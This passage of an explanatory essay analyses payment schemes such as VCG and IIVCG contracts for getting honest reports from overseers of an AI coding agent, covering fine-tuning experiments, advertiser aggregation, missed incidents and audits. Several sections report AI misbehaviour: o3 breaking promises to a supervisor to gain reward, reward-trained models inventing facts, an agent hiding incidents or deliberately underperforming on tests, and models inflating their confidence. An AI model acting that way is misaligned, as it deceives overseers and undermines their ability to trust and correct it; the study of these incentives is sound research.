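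Researchers tested how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They trained some copies of a model on made-up documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and other copies on documents in which these preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned the opposite. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

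The late version is closer to the agent in the economic models because it chooses what it thinks will earn reward. Højmark and colleagues count this behaviour as a clear alignment failure because the model acts against its developers' intentions. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so a model that responds to reward in coding tasks might not do so elsewhere.

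A model that does pursue reward may increase its score without improving the result. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models against automated graders and found that 41% to 66% of the gain in reward came without better quality. Models trained on a grader that gave higher scores to confident detail invented facts about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of tests. Models trained on a second grader, which gave higher scores to signs of diligence, deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions.

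Even "unbounded" rewards have a practical limit, because a large enough bonus gives the agent a reason to conceal incidents. Suppose the coding agent can conceal every incident, but doing so lowers its payoff by 3. With a bonus of 2.5 for a clean record, concealment would earn it −0.5 and careful work 1.25, so the agent has no reason to hide anything. With a bonus of 25, concealment would earn 22 and careful work 21.5, so the agent would do better by concealing incidents, even though the larger bonus costs the overseers no money.

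The coordinator may need more than a small bonus, because it doesn't know the model's preferences exactly. If careful work is 1.5 less attractive to the model, rather than 1, the bonus has to be at least 3.75. Bergemann and colleagues analyse a similar problem in which an agent's preferred action is off target by an unknown amount. If the designer estimates this bias correctly, a suitable reward cancels it, but any error in the estimate moves the action off target.

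The designer may also be uncertain about a model's capabilities. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a model can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. In their example, the designer tests a model and then limits which actions it may take. If more capable models are also better aligned, the designer does as well as if it knew everything about the model, because pretending to be weaker only brings tighter limits. If more capable models are worse aligned, the test is useless, and the designer can do no better than set the same limit for every model.

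If the coding agent hid an ability, the decision could change. Suppose the model deliberately did badly in tests, so that careful work seemed to give a clean result only 70% of the time. Care would then appear to raise the chance of a clean result by 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the overseers' values would have to add up to 5 rather than 2.5 to justify careful work. Two overseers with values of 1.5 each would get hasty work, although careful work would be better. More reward may not solve this, since training can reinforce careful work only if the model sometimes does it.

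Imperfect obedience does less damage if the coordinator knows how often the model disobeys. Suppose the trained model takes care in 80% of the tasks where it should. Ordering careful work then gives a clean result 82% of the time and costs 0.8 on average. If the regulator values a clean result at 1.5, the developer's charge for the switch from hasty to careful work falls from 0.4 to 0.32, and honest reporting is still optimal. But if the coordinator wrongly assumes full obedience and charges 0.4, a developer that values a clean result at 1.1 pays 0.4 for an improvement worth about 0.35 to it. It would do better to report a value below 1.0 and accept hasty work.

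## What happened when such payments were tried on language models

Researchers have tried VCG-style payments on language models, but in an easier setting than the coding agent's. Whoever runs the scheme trains the model or picks its answer directly, so there is no hidden action. These studies can therefore test whether payments make honest reports worthwhile, but not whether an agent would do what an IIVCG contract rewards.

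### Groups that share one fine-tuned model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a provider that fine-tunes a single model for several groups, such as the departments of a company, because a separate model for each would cost too much. Each group reports how many members it has and a reward model that scores every possible answer to a prompt. The provider then trains the model θ that maximizes

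Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(θ) − D(θ).

Here wᵢ is the size of group i, and vᵢ(θ) is the average score its reward model gives θ's answers. D(θ) is a penalty for moving away from the original model, which plays the same role as the agent's cost in the coding example. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The provider rescales every reward model, for instance so that its highest score is 1, which stops a group from multiplying all its scores. But a group can still lower the scores of the answers it likes least. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group's scores differ and none is zero, some such lie beats honesty whatever the other groups report. If the lowest score is already zero, the group cannot lower it, but they show that another profitable lie very probably exists for many common penalties. Only a group that likes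 all answers equally never has a reason to lie.

Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B, and initially gives each with probability 0.5. Two groups have one member each, and the penalty is the KL divergence. The first group scores A at 1 and B at 0.5, while the second scores A at 0 and B at 1. The table shows what happens if the first group lies about B.

| First group's score for B | Chance of answer A | True value to the first group | Charge | Net gain |
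|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 38% | 0.689 | 0.028 | 0.661 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.120 | 0.630 |

Without a charge, the lie raises the group's value from 0.689 to 0.750. The charge in the table is the externality payment, with the penalty D counted as part of everyone else's welfare. Sun and colleagues prove that this charge makes honesty about both scores and group sizes a dominant strategy, that an honest group never loses by joining, and that no group receives money. For the KL penalty, any other truthful charge differs from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report, as with IIVCG contracts.

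In practice the provider estimates scores, for example by averaging over a sample of a model's answers. If these estimates are off by at most ε, a group can gain at most 2wᵢε by lying about its reward model. The provider might overestimate the chosen model's value to the group by up to wᵢε and underestimate a better model's value by the same amount, so the group loses at most 2wᵢε by being honest. For a group of seven with scores between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 allows a gain of at most 0.14, while the group's value could be as high as 7. The bound assumes that training still finds the best model for the estimated scores.

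### The experiment with harmlessness and humour

Sun and colleagues tested the charge on Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two tasks. In the first, the model was a chat assistant, and one group cared about harmlessness while the other cared about humour. In the second, it summarized Reddit posts, and one group cared about the quality of the summaries while the other cared about their faithfulness. The two groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

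Training a new model for every combination of reports would have taken a lot of compute. The researchers instead trained one model on each of the two reward models and blended the trained models in different proportions. The scheme then chose the best blend from this finite list.

The experiments tested two ways a group could lie. It could multiply its reported size by some factor, which required no knowledge of the other group. It could also subtract part of the other group's scores from its own, which required some idea of what the other group wanted. Both lies gave the group a model it liked better. Once the group had to pay the charge, though, reporting honestly gave it the highest net gain in every case tested.

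A further simulation had three groups that valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, with 4, 5 and 3 members. The helpfulness group misstated its size while the others were honest:

| Reported size, as a multiple of the true size | Value to the helpfulness group | Net gain after the charge | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 1 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
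| 2 | 3.54 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 4.00 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Without the charge, the group could almost quadruple its value by claiming three times its true size, while greatly reducing the value everyone else gets. The charge makes that claim cost the group 6.51 and leaves it much worse off. A claim of 1.5 times the true size does no harm because it doesn't change which model the scheme picks.

The experiment is good evidence that a group can gain from simple lies when there is no charge. It is much weaker evidence that the charge works, because that result was close to a mathematical certainty. When a scheme picks the best option from a fixed list and charges externality payments, honesty is optimal whatever is on the list. Each "group" was also only a reward model with a size attached, and the researchers chose its lies. The age of Llama-2 therefore matters less than it would in a test of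 the model's abilities.

A provider that copied the method would also need to keep the list independent of what the groups reported, as it was in the experiment. If the provider trained the models for blending on the groups' reported scores, a group could change the list by lying, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

In another test, Sun and colleagues found that the charge only weakly discourages small lies. They simulated 100,000 random cases with five groups and ten possible answers. One group raised its score for its favourite answer and lowered its score for its least favourite by the same amount. With a change of 0.1, the group's value rose by about 0.018 on average, but its net gain after the charge fell by 0.0056. With a change of 0.001, its value rose by about 0.0011 and its net gain fell by only 0.00001. A tiny error in the charge could therefore make a small exaggeration profitable.

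### Why exact charges are expensive

Each group's charge depends on how well the others could have done without it. Calculating this takes a line of arithmetic for the coding agent, but for a fine-tuned model it takes another training run without the group's report, so a provider with ten groups would have to train eleven models. The researchers avoided these extra runs by using a finite list of blends, from which they could look up the best blend for any set of groups.

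Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts, each of which gives up something:

- **Use saved checkpoints.** Training usually leaves behind intermediate versions of the model. The provider can take whichever version suits the other groups best as an estimate of what they could have had. This needs no extra training and never produces a negative charge. But the group's own report influenced those versions, so honesty is no longer guaranteed. Sun and colleagues expect that the effect would be hard to exploit in practice.
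- **Stop the extra runs early.** The provider trains a model without the group but doesn't finish the job. The group's report has no influence on this model, so honesty remains optimal. But the unfinished model may serve the other groups worse than the final one does, in which case the charge is negative and the provider has to pay the group.

The second shortcut seems safer if honest reports are the main goal, but it still requires some extra training for each group, and the provider may collect less money. There is little room for a rule that needs less computation and keeps charges truthful, voluntary and never negative, because Sun and colleagues prove that any such charge must come arbitrarily close to the exact one in some cases.

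### What goes wrong when the choice is only approximately best

Both shortcuts concern the charge, but a more serious problem arises if the provider can't find the best model. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) illustrates this with an auction that mistakenly gives the object to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values the object at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, so that she comes second and wins. Bob would then want to bid below Alice, and nobody has a dominant strategy any more.

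The proof that VCG payments are truthful assumes that the coordinator finds the best option. If the coordinator misses it, a participant may gain by lying in a way that leads the coordinator to that option.

The same thing can happen in training. In the example with two answers, if training stops early and responds to only half the difference between the answers' total scores, honest reports lead the model to give answer B 56% of the time instead of the optimal 62%. The first group prefers A, but it can now gain about 0.008 by claiming to like both answers equally, which moves the model to the optimal mixture. The group gets less of the answer it prefers, but its charge falls by more than its value does.

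Nisan and Ronen show that VCG payments stop being truthful with nearly all approximate methods for combinatorial auctions, where bidders want different bundles of items. An approximate method stays truthful only if it picks the best allocation from a limited set, and any such method will sometimes fail to give an item to the only bidder who wants it. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, likewise found that VCG-style payments stop being truthful with a greedy method.

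Nisan and Ronen also propose a remedy. Participants report their values and may add an appeal, which is an instruction to try the algorithm on different inputs as well. The coordinator keeps whichever result has the highest declared welfare. Someone who thinks a lie would improve the result can then report honestly and put the lie in the appeal. This works well if the algorithm takes little compute to run, but in fine-tuning, every appeal could require another training run.

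### Choosing among sampled replies

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, avoid training altogether. In their setting, a user asks a chatbot a question and several advertisers would like to influence the reply. The advertisers take the place of overseers. The platform wants high rewards for the advertisers, but it also wants the reply to stay close to what its ordinary model would have written. The best way to balance the two is to return reply y with a probability proportional to

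π_ref(y) · exp(Σᵢ rᵢ(y)/τ),

where π_ref(y) is the chance that the ordinary model gives this reply, rᵢ(y) is advertiser i's reward for it, and τ sets how much weight the ordinary model gets.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, because that would require a sum over every possible text. The platform can only approximate them, and ordinary VCG payments would then lose their guarantee. The mechanism that Soumalias and colleagues designed, called MOSAIC, works as follows:

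1. A language model writes M candidate replies. Its instructions can include a short description of each advertiser.
2. The platform finds each advertiser's reward for every candidate. An advertiser can supply these rewards through a language model of its own, which MOSAIC treats as favouring the replies that it would write more often than the ordinary model.
3. MOSAIC draws one candidate at random, with better odds for candidates that have high total rewards. It also corrects for the fact that the generating model may write some replies more often than the ordinary model would.
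4. Each advertiser pays a charge based on a 1987 result by Jean-Charles Rochet.

As M grows, the chance of each reply approaches the ideal one. Honesty is optimal even when M is small, and the reason lies in the charge. Hold the candidates and the other advertisers' reports fixed, and let U(r) be the net gain of an honest advertiser with rewards r. Rochet's result requires two things of U. Its slope with respect to the reward for a candidate must equal the probability that MOSAIC returns that candidate, and its graph must curve upwards. MOSAIC's probabilities allow both, with

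U(r) = τ log Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ + βⱼ) + C.

The sum runs over the candidates, βⱼ contains the other advertisers' rewards and the correction from step 3, and C is a constant that the advertiser cannot influence. The charge is the advertiser's average reported reward minus U. An advertiser that reports r̂ when its true rewards are r gets the value at r of the tangent line to U at r̂. U curves upward, so this line is never above it, and the advertiser never gets more by lying than the U(r) it gets by reporting truthfully.

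With the constant Soumalias and colleagues choose, the charge is exactly Clarke's externality payment for a smaller problem, although they present their payments as an alternative to VCG. In this smaller problem, the platform can choose only how likely to make each of the M candidates, and it incurs a KL penalty. If the candidates are the two answers in the earlier example, MOSAIC gives the first group the same net gain from reporting honestly, 0.661. MOSAIC therefore fits Nisan and Ronen's exception, because it solves a limited problem exactly instead of solving the full problem approximately.

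This works only if an advertiser's report doesn't affect which candidates are available. The descriptions in step 1 are a weak point, since the advertisers write them. Soumalias and colleagues want the descriptions to be factual and easy to verify, but their proof of honesty takes the candidates as given, so it doesn't cover an advertiser that tries to influence the candidates through a clever description.

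MOSAIC also can't promise every honest advertiser a positive net gain, because an advertiser may dislike every candidate. It does guarantee a gain of at least zero to an advertiser that dislikes none of them. An unhappy advertiser may not be better off staying out, since the user will still get a reply that may favour a competitor. If joining doesn't change the candidates, the formula implies that an honest advertiser never does worse by joining than by staying out. That comparison would also suit a regulator, which the coordinator can't exclude.

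The main experiment used Llama-2 7B with 50 questions, 25 repetitions of each and two fictitious advertisers per question. One question asked how to learn a musical instrument online, and the advertisers were a company offering music lessons and a shop selling instruments. The reply mentioned both advertisers when the generating model had information about them, and neither when it didn't.

MOSAIC was also much faster when the model generating its candidate replies was given descriptions of the advertisers. With four of these candidates, its replies were more likely under the ideal distribution than with 20 candidates generated without the descriptions. With 20 candidates and the descriptions, it came close to the researchers' estimate of the best possible result. Producing those 20 candidates took 60.5 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 12.0 seconds for a single reply. In further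 tests with five and ten advertisers, 20 candidates were still enough.

Advertisers gained on average when the generating model had their descriptions and lost on average when it did not. Soumalias and colleagues set the constant C so that advertisers who contribute more to the result also gain more. With this adjustment, the correlation between an advertiser's reward and its net gain was 0.8, compared with 0.4 without it. The replies became somewhat less similar to those of the ordinary model, and the researchers use this similarity to measure usefulness to the user. The experiments measured speed, value and revenue but did not simulate advertisers who lie, so only the proof supports the claim that the payments encourage honesty.

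### Asking for comparisons instead of values

Both designs need a number for every answer, but an overseer such as a regulator may know that it prefers one outcome to another without being able to say by how much. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numbers with comparisons, like those that annotators make when developers tune language models. However, its experiments simulate an electricity market and involve no language model.

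In their model, a planner divides a task among participants who each bear a private cost. The planner assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of d known features and has to learn the weights. It asks each participant to compare K pairs of options, which it selects to be as informative as possible. It also assumes that people are less consistent when two options are close. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the chance that someone prefers option a to option a′ is

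1 / (1 + exp(−[u(a) − u(a′)])),

where u is the participant's net gain from an option. The planner finds the weights that best explain the answers, then uses the estimated costs to choose an allocation and calculate VCG payments.

Because the estimates contain errors, honesty is only approximately optimal. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a participant's gain from lying is at most roughly proportional to d/√K. Halving this limit therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. The limit doesn't depend on the number of possible allocations, which helps when there are too many to compare directly. The same bound limits how much an honest participant can lose by joining.

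In the simulation, households let a grid operator adjust their heating and cooling in return for payment. One household answered 1,000 comparisons as if its cost parameters, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, were higher or lower than they really were. The table gives the most it gained in any run, both with VCG payments and with a rule that paid households their estimated costs.

| Change in the household's cost parameters | Largest gain when paid its estimated cost | Largest gain with VCG payments |
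|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

VCG payments removed most of the benefit of lying but not quite all of it. With fewer comparisons, lies could still pay.

The planner infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they answer, assuming a known amount of randomness in their answers. That assumption would need attention before anyone used this method for overseers. If an institution follows a written policy and answers twice as decisively as the planner expects, the planner will estimate its stakes at twice their true size. The institution would then have too much influence even though it answered truthfully.

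Landolt and colleagues also study repeated use, where the planner alternates between asking questions and making decisions. The total gain from lying over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average gain per round falls towards zero. Repeated use is less well explored for language models. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), which proposes a method without payments, notes that payment schemes for fine-tuning mostly cover a single round or data collected in advance.

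### Tests in which language models do the reporting

None of these studies used real human or institutional overseers. In the simulations of lying, the researchers specified the false reports in advance, so nobody had to understand the payment rule and decide how to respond to it. Some 2026 experiments on newer models do include such a decision, but language models make it.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of six models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 families. Each model proposed an answer and reported its confidence, and a coordinator passed on the two answers with the highest reported confidence. When the instructions rewarded a model for being selected, reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost 96% of the models that could reach the top two by exaggerating their confidence did so.

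The researchers then added a score that rewards accurate confidence reports. The exaggeration fell to 0.070, but 52% of those models still exaggerated enough to reach the top two. A small exaggeration of size d lowers such a score by only about d², while selection brings a fixed reward, so a model just below the cutoff still gains by exaggerating.

The full payment rule cancels the reward for being selected, charges each model the Clarke payment for displacing others, and adds credit for correct answers and accurate confidence. In the test, the models could see the expected payoff of every possible report and chose one themselves. The average gap between a model's report and its original belief was 0.014, compared with 0.325 under the accuracy score alone. A simpler rule, without the Clarke charge or the credit for correct answers, had a slightly smaller gap of 0.007 and reproduced the right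 selection more often, in 92.5% of cases against 85.5%. However, lies that changed which model was selected were less common under the full rule, at 0.8% against 2.1%.

This suggests that much of the improvement came from cancelling the reward for selection, which both rules do. The coordinator could cancel that reward because it knew exactly what selection was worth to each model. That isn't possible with overseers, whose values are private.

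Models also differ in how they respond to a truthful rule. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran 30 trials with each of two models in a bidding task where an honest bid was optimal in theory. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time. The older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. The outcome was still efficient in all 60 trials, but larger errors could have changed who won. An overseer that let a language model write its reports would need to check that the model follows the incentive.

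Researchers have tested hidden effort in separate experiments. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), for example, two models work as a team, and each decides whether to make a query at a cost of 0.10. Half of the reward depends on the team's success. The researchers set these rewards themselves rather than deriving them from overseers' reports. A test of an IIVCG contract would need both overseers who report their values and an agent whose effort they can't see.

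## How unseen or misreported outcomes break truthfulness

An IIVCG contract calculates the bill from the outcome, so it works only if the bill reflects what really happened. The proof of truthfulness assumes that everyone sees the same outcome, that nobody can alter the record of it, and that everyone knows how likely each outcome is under each action.

Georgiadis points out in *Module 6*, a set of lecture notes, that the basic hidden-action model requires all parties to observe the outcome and an outsider, such as a court, to be able to verify it. The first condition can hold without the second. For example, a developer and a regulator might both know about a data leak but be unable to prove it to whoever collects the payments.

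The second and third steps of the proof rely on the assumptions about outcomes. The second step requires the agent's most profitable action to be a*, the action with the highest declared welfare, and the agent's profit depends on the recorded outcome. The third step requires each overseer's average payment to equal hᵢ − W₋ᵢ(a*), and the coordinator calculates that average from the assumed probabilities. A faulty record can break either step even if every overseer reports its values honestly.

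### Missed incidents at a known rate

Suppose reviewers notice a fraction d of the coding agent's incidents and never raise a false alarm. An unnoticed incident still harms the overseers, but it leaves a clean record. Careful work causes an incident 10% of the time and hasty work 50% of the time, so their chances of a clean record are 1 − 0.1d and 1 − 0.5d, respectively. Care therefore raises the chance of a clean record by only 0.4d.

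If the agent can't owe money, the cheapest contract again pays a bonus B for a clean record and nothing for a recorded incident. The agent takes care if 0.4d × B is at least 1, so B has to be 2.5/d. With careful work, the agent's expected pay is then

(1 − 0.1d) × 2.5/d = 2.5/d − 0.25.

| Share of incidents noticed | Bonus for a clean record | Expected pay for careful work | Agent's expected profit | Minimum stake for each of two overseers |
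|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 2.375 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 24.75 | 23.75 | 12.375 |

Careful work still costs the agent 1, so the whole increase in its payment is extra profit. The increase also makes it much harder to keep participation voluntary. Two overseers with a known minimum stake of 1.5 each can always pay 3 in total, which is enough only if reviewers notice at least 77% of incidents.

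The problem is milder if the agent can owe money. The coordinator can then divide the part of each bill that depends on the outcome by d, the chance that an incident is recorded, so that larger penalties make up for missed incidents. With d = 0.5 and two overseers who value a clean result at 1.5, each still pays 0.55 after a clean record but receives 2.45 after a recorded incident, instead of 0.95. On average, each still pays 0.4, and the agent still prefers care by 0.2. Missed incidents then cost the overseers nothing extra on average, but the agent's operator needs a bigger bond.

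False alarms add to the cost. If reviewers also record an incident after a fraction f of clean results, the bonus must be 2.5/(d − f). With d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the bonus is 6.25 and the expected pay is about 5.4. If f equals d, the record is unrelated to what happened, and no bonus can motivate care.

The problem is even worse if haste makes incidents harder to notice, for example because a hasty agent skips the logging. Suppose reviewers notice every incident after careful work but only a fifth of those after hasty work. Careful and hasty work then each lead to a recorded incident 10% of the time, so the agent is paid the same for careful work even though it costs the agent more. Alon and colleagues guarantee that payments can always motivate the action with the highest declared welfare, but only if payments can depend on the same outcomes the overseers care about. Here the overseers care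 about all incidents, but payments can depend only on recorded ones.

### Missed incidents that the coordinator ignores

Now suppose reviewers notice half of all incidents, but the coordinator writes the externality contract as if they noticed every one. Both overseers honestly report 1.5. Each pays 0.55 after a clean record and receives 0.95 after a recorded incident, so the agent gets 3 more in total for a clean record. Care raises the chance of a clean record from 75% to 95%, which is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to the agent. Since care costs it 1, the agent works hastily.

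The agent would take care if the reports totaled at least 5. Suppose the developer claims 3.6. Declared welfare is then 0.9 × 5.1 − 1 = 3.59, and the most the regulator could have had alone is 0.75. The developer pays 0.75 − 3.59 + 3.6 = 0.76 after a clean record and receives 2.84 after a recorded incident.

| Developer's report | Agent works | Value to the developer | Developer's average payment | Developer's net gain | Regulator's net gain |
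|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (honest) | hastily | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 3.6 | carefully | 1.35 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.275 |

The proof fails at its second step. With honest reports, the agent's best response is no longer a*, but the developer's lie makes the payments large enough to make a* the best response again. The lie also raises welfare from 1.5 to 1.7. But the regulator gains more from it than the developer does, so each overseer would rather let the other exaggerate. If the regulator reports 3.6, the developer gets 1.275 by being honest and only 1.17 by also claiming 3.6. Each overseer therefore has to guess what the other will do, which a dominant strategy would make unnecessary.

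The third step can fail too, even when the agent does what it should. If the overseers value a clean result at 3 and 4, their reports are large enough to motivate care despite the missed incidents. The developer should pay nothing on average, but it pays 0.3 after a clean record, which now occurs 95% of the time, and receives 2.7 the other 5% of the time. Its average payment is therefore 0.15, or 0.05 times its own report, because 5% of tasks end in an incident for which it gets no compensation. By reporting 1.1 instead of 3, it would pay only 0.055 on average and still get careful work. The same fault in the record therefore gives overseers a reason to exaggerate when stakes are low and to understate when they are high.

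With the smallest possible bonus, the agent becomes hasty if reviewers miss even a few incidents. A total bonus of 3.33, as in the larger-bonus contract for overseers with a stake of 1.5, still motivates care if reviewers notice at least 75% of incidents.

### Wrong probabilities

The coordinator can also get the probabilities wrong even when the record is perfect. Suppose the real tasks are harder than the test tasks, so careful work gives a clean result 80% of the time, but the coordinator still assumes 90%. The overseers value a clean result at 3 and 4, so care is still worthwhile.

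An honest developer doesn't notice the mistake, because it still gets 2.7 after either outcome. Claiming 10 would gain it nothing if the assumed 90% were right, but now brings it 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4 on average. As long as the lie changes neither the coordinator's decision nor the agent's action, the extra gain is

(assumed chance − true chance) × (report − true value).

Here the gain is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. It grows without limit, because exaggerating more amounts to betting more on incidents at odds that are too generous. If the true chance of a clean result were higher than the coordinator assumed, an overseer would gain by understating instead. The developer is probably the party most likely to spot such an error, since it built the agent and has tested it most.

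The coordinator can limit the damage by keeping the outcome-dependent part of an overseer's bill from growing with that overseer's own report. For example, it could fix that part at 2 for each overseer whenever it wants careful work, since the total of 4 is enough to motivate care at the true probabilities. A developer that exaggerates then changes its bill only if it changes the decision, so very large lies bring no extra reward. Honesty is still not exactly optimal, because the charge for switching to careful work is slightly wrong, and an honest overseer now bears some of the risk of an incident.

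Contracts designed for unknown probabilities solve a narrower problem. The affine contracts that Zuo recommends still depend on the average result of each action. With two outcomes, that average is the chance of a clean result, which is the number the coordinator got wrong.

Zuo's approach is more useful if incidents vary in severity. The coordinator might know the average damage from careful and hasty work, but not whether it comes from many small bugs or a few large leaks. If each overseer's loss is proportional to the damage, the agent's choice and the average bills under the externality contract depend only on those averages, and the contract remains truthful. This no longer holds if, for example, the regulator considers one large leak far worse than many bugs that do the same total damage.

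Zuo summarises a 2015 result by Carroll for a different case, in which the principal knows only some of the actions available to the agent. A linear contract again gives the best guaranteed payoff. In 2024, Marku and colleagues studied the same kind of uncertainty in common agency. Like Zuo's theorem, these results don't give a principal a reason to reveal its values.

### When the party that reports the outcome also pays

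The contract that satisfies individual rationality (IR) and limited liability (LL) charges the developer 1.625 after a clean result and 0.375 after an incident. If the coordinator relies on the developer's report of the outcome, the developer can save 1.25 by reporting an incident after a clean result, even if it has reported its values truthfully.

The agent would soon learn that it receives 0.75 in total however it works, so it would work hastily. The developer would then get 3 − 0.375 = 2.625 on average, less than the 2.7 it would get by always reporting outcomes truthfully. The regulator's gain would fall from 3.6 to 3.125 and the agent's profit from 2 to 0.75. The developer would therefore like to commit to telling the truth, but once the agent has produced a clean result, the developer pays less by lying about it.

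If the agent's operator reports the outcome, the temptation reverses, since the operator earns 2.5 more by declaring a clean result. The coordinator can't remove it by adjusting the payments, because without that difference of 2.5 the agent wouldn't take care.

Georgiadis gives a short proof that when only the principal sees the result, its total payment must be the same after every result. Otherwise, the principal would always report the cheaper result. But the agent won't work unless its pay varies with the result, so after a bad result some of the principal's money has to go somewhere other than to the agent, which economists call burning money.

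A sole overseer of the coding agent would have to pay 2.5 every time. The agent would receive the money after a clean result, and the money would be burned after an incident. This raises the overseer's expected cost from 2.25 to 2.5 and wastes 0.25 per task. Georgiadis shows that when there are many possible results and the agent dislikes risk, the best contract burns money only after the worst result, the one that most strongly indicates low effort, and pays the same wage after every other result. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) likewise finds that pay varies less than it would with verifiable measures of performance.

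As Georgiadis notes, the principal could avoid wasting the money by selling the right to it in advance. A third party would pay 0.25 per task to receive 2.5 whenever the overseer declares an incident.

With two overseers, one can act as the third party who reports the outcome. The IIVCG formula fixes each overseer's average payment, but the agent responds only to the total, so the coordinator can charge the whole bonus to the other overseer. If both value a clean result at 1.5, the regulator could pay a flat 0.4 and report whether an incident occurred. The developer would pay 0.7 after a clean result and receive 2.3 after an incident, so its average payment would also be 0.4. The agent would still prefer care by 0.2. If the agent couldn't owe money, the developer would have to fund the whole bonus alone, so the coordinator would have to know that the developer's stake is at least 2.25.

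This arrangement removes the regulator's financial reason to lie, but it doesn't give the regulator a reason to investigate carefully. A small outside interest, such as a wish to look strict or a payment from the developer, could therefore determine what it reports. The developer gains 3 whenever the regulator wrongly declares an incident. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that report their own confidence. Scoring those reports for accuracy no longer makes honesty optimal once they also determine whether the agent may act without approval.

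*Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations* (Lang, 2023) discusses another weakness of payments to third parties. After the principal gives the agent a bad evaluation, both would rather split the money than give it to an outsider. If they expect to renegotiate, the principal again has a reason to misreport, and the agent has less reason to work.

Lang replaces the third party with a lottery. If an agent's satisfaction equals the square root of its pay, the contract could give it 4 for a good evaluation and either 0 or 8, with equal probability, for a bad one. The principal pays 4 on average in both cases, so it gains nothing by lying, but a bad evaluation cuts the agent's average satisfaction from 2 to about 1.41. If the agent can judge its own work well enough, the contract needs the lottery only when the principal's evaluation and the agent's disagree, which doesn't happen if both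 are honest.

Lang's method requires an agent that is more risk-averse than the principal. An employee may be, but a company that runs an AI agent on thousands of tasks has little reason to mind a lottery on each one. A coordinator that rewards the model through training doesn't need a lottery, because the overseer can pay a flat fee while the model's reward varies with the evaluation. Nobody then has to burn any money, and the overseer has no financial reason to misreport, though again it isn't paid to be accurate.

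### Audits and what they cost

Another remedy is to pay somebody to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts between two parties when only one sees a random result, such as the return on a firm's investment. The other can learn the result only through a costly audit, which always reveals the truth. Townsend proves that the informed party's payment must be the same for every result that isn't audited. When there is an audit, the payment plus the audit's cost must be less than that fixed amount, or the informed party wouldn't ask for the audit. Under further assumptions, the best contract of this type requires an audit only when the result is bad. Townsend uses this to explain ordinary bonds, which pay a fixed amount unless the firm declares bankruptcy and opens its books.

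For the coding agent, the developer would pay 1.625 by default and could request an audit if it suspected an incident. If the audit confirmed the incident, the developer would pay 0.375 plus the auditor's fee, so it would request an audit only if the fee were below 1.25. With a careful agent, audits would follow about 10% of tasks. If the agent's operator reported the outcome instead, the auditor would have to check claims of clean results, which make up 90% of tasks. Relying on reports from the party that pays is therefore cheaper.

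Random audits can be cheaper still. Suppose the auditor checks a fraction π of the developer's incident claims, and a false claim costs the developer a fine F on top of the full payment. Lying doesn't pay if

π ≥ 1.25/(1.25 + F).

With a fine of 5, the auditor has to check one claim in five, or about 2% of all tasks. Townsend shows that random audits can improve on the best contract without random audits. He also shows that if the penalty can be severe enough, audits can be made arbitrarily rare, but not eliminated.

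Limited liability makes truthful reporting harder to enforce when the operator reports the outcome. Under the same contract, the operator receives 3.25 for a clean result and 0.75 after an incident, and the harshest penalty for lying is to pay it nothing. If the auditor checks a share π of its claims, the operator has no reason to lie only when (1 − π) × 3.25 is at most 0.75, so the auditor has to check at least 77% of them. An operator's bond would allow larger fines and fewer checks.

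The coordinator could also ask both the developer and the operator what happened, order an audit only if they disagree, and charge the audit to whichever of them was wrong. If both saw the outcome and the audit is accurate, neither gains from a false claim, so in theory no audits are needed. This works because their interests are opposed. Agreement between two overseers who both pay less after an incident would be much weaker evidence.

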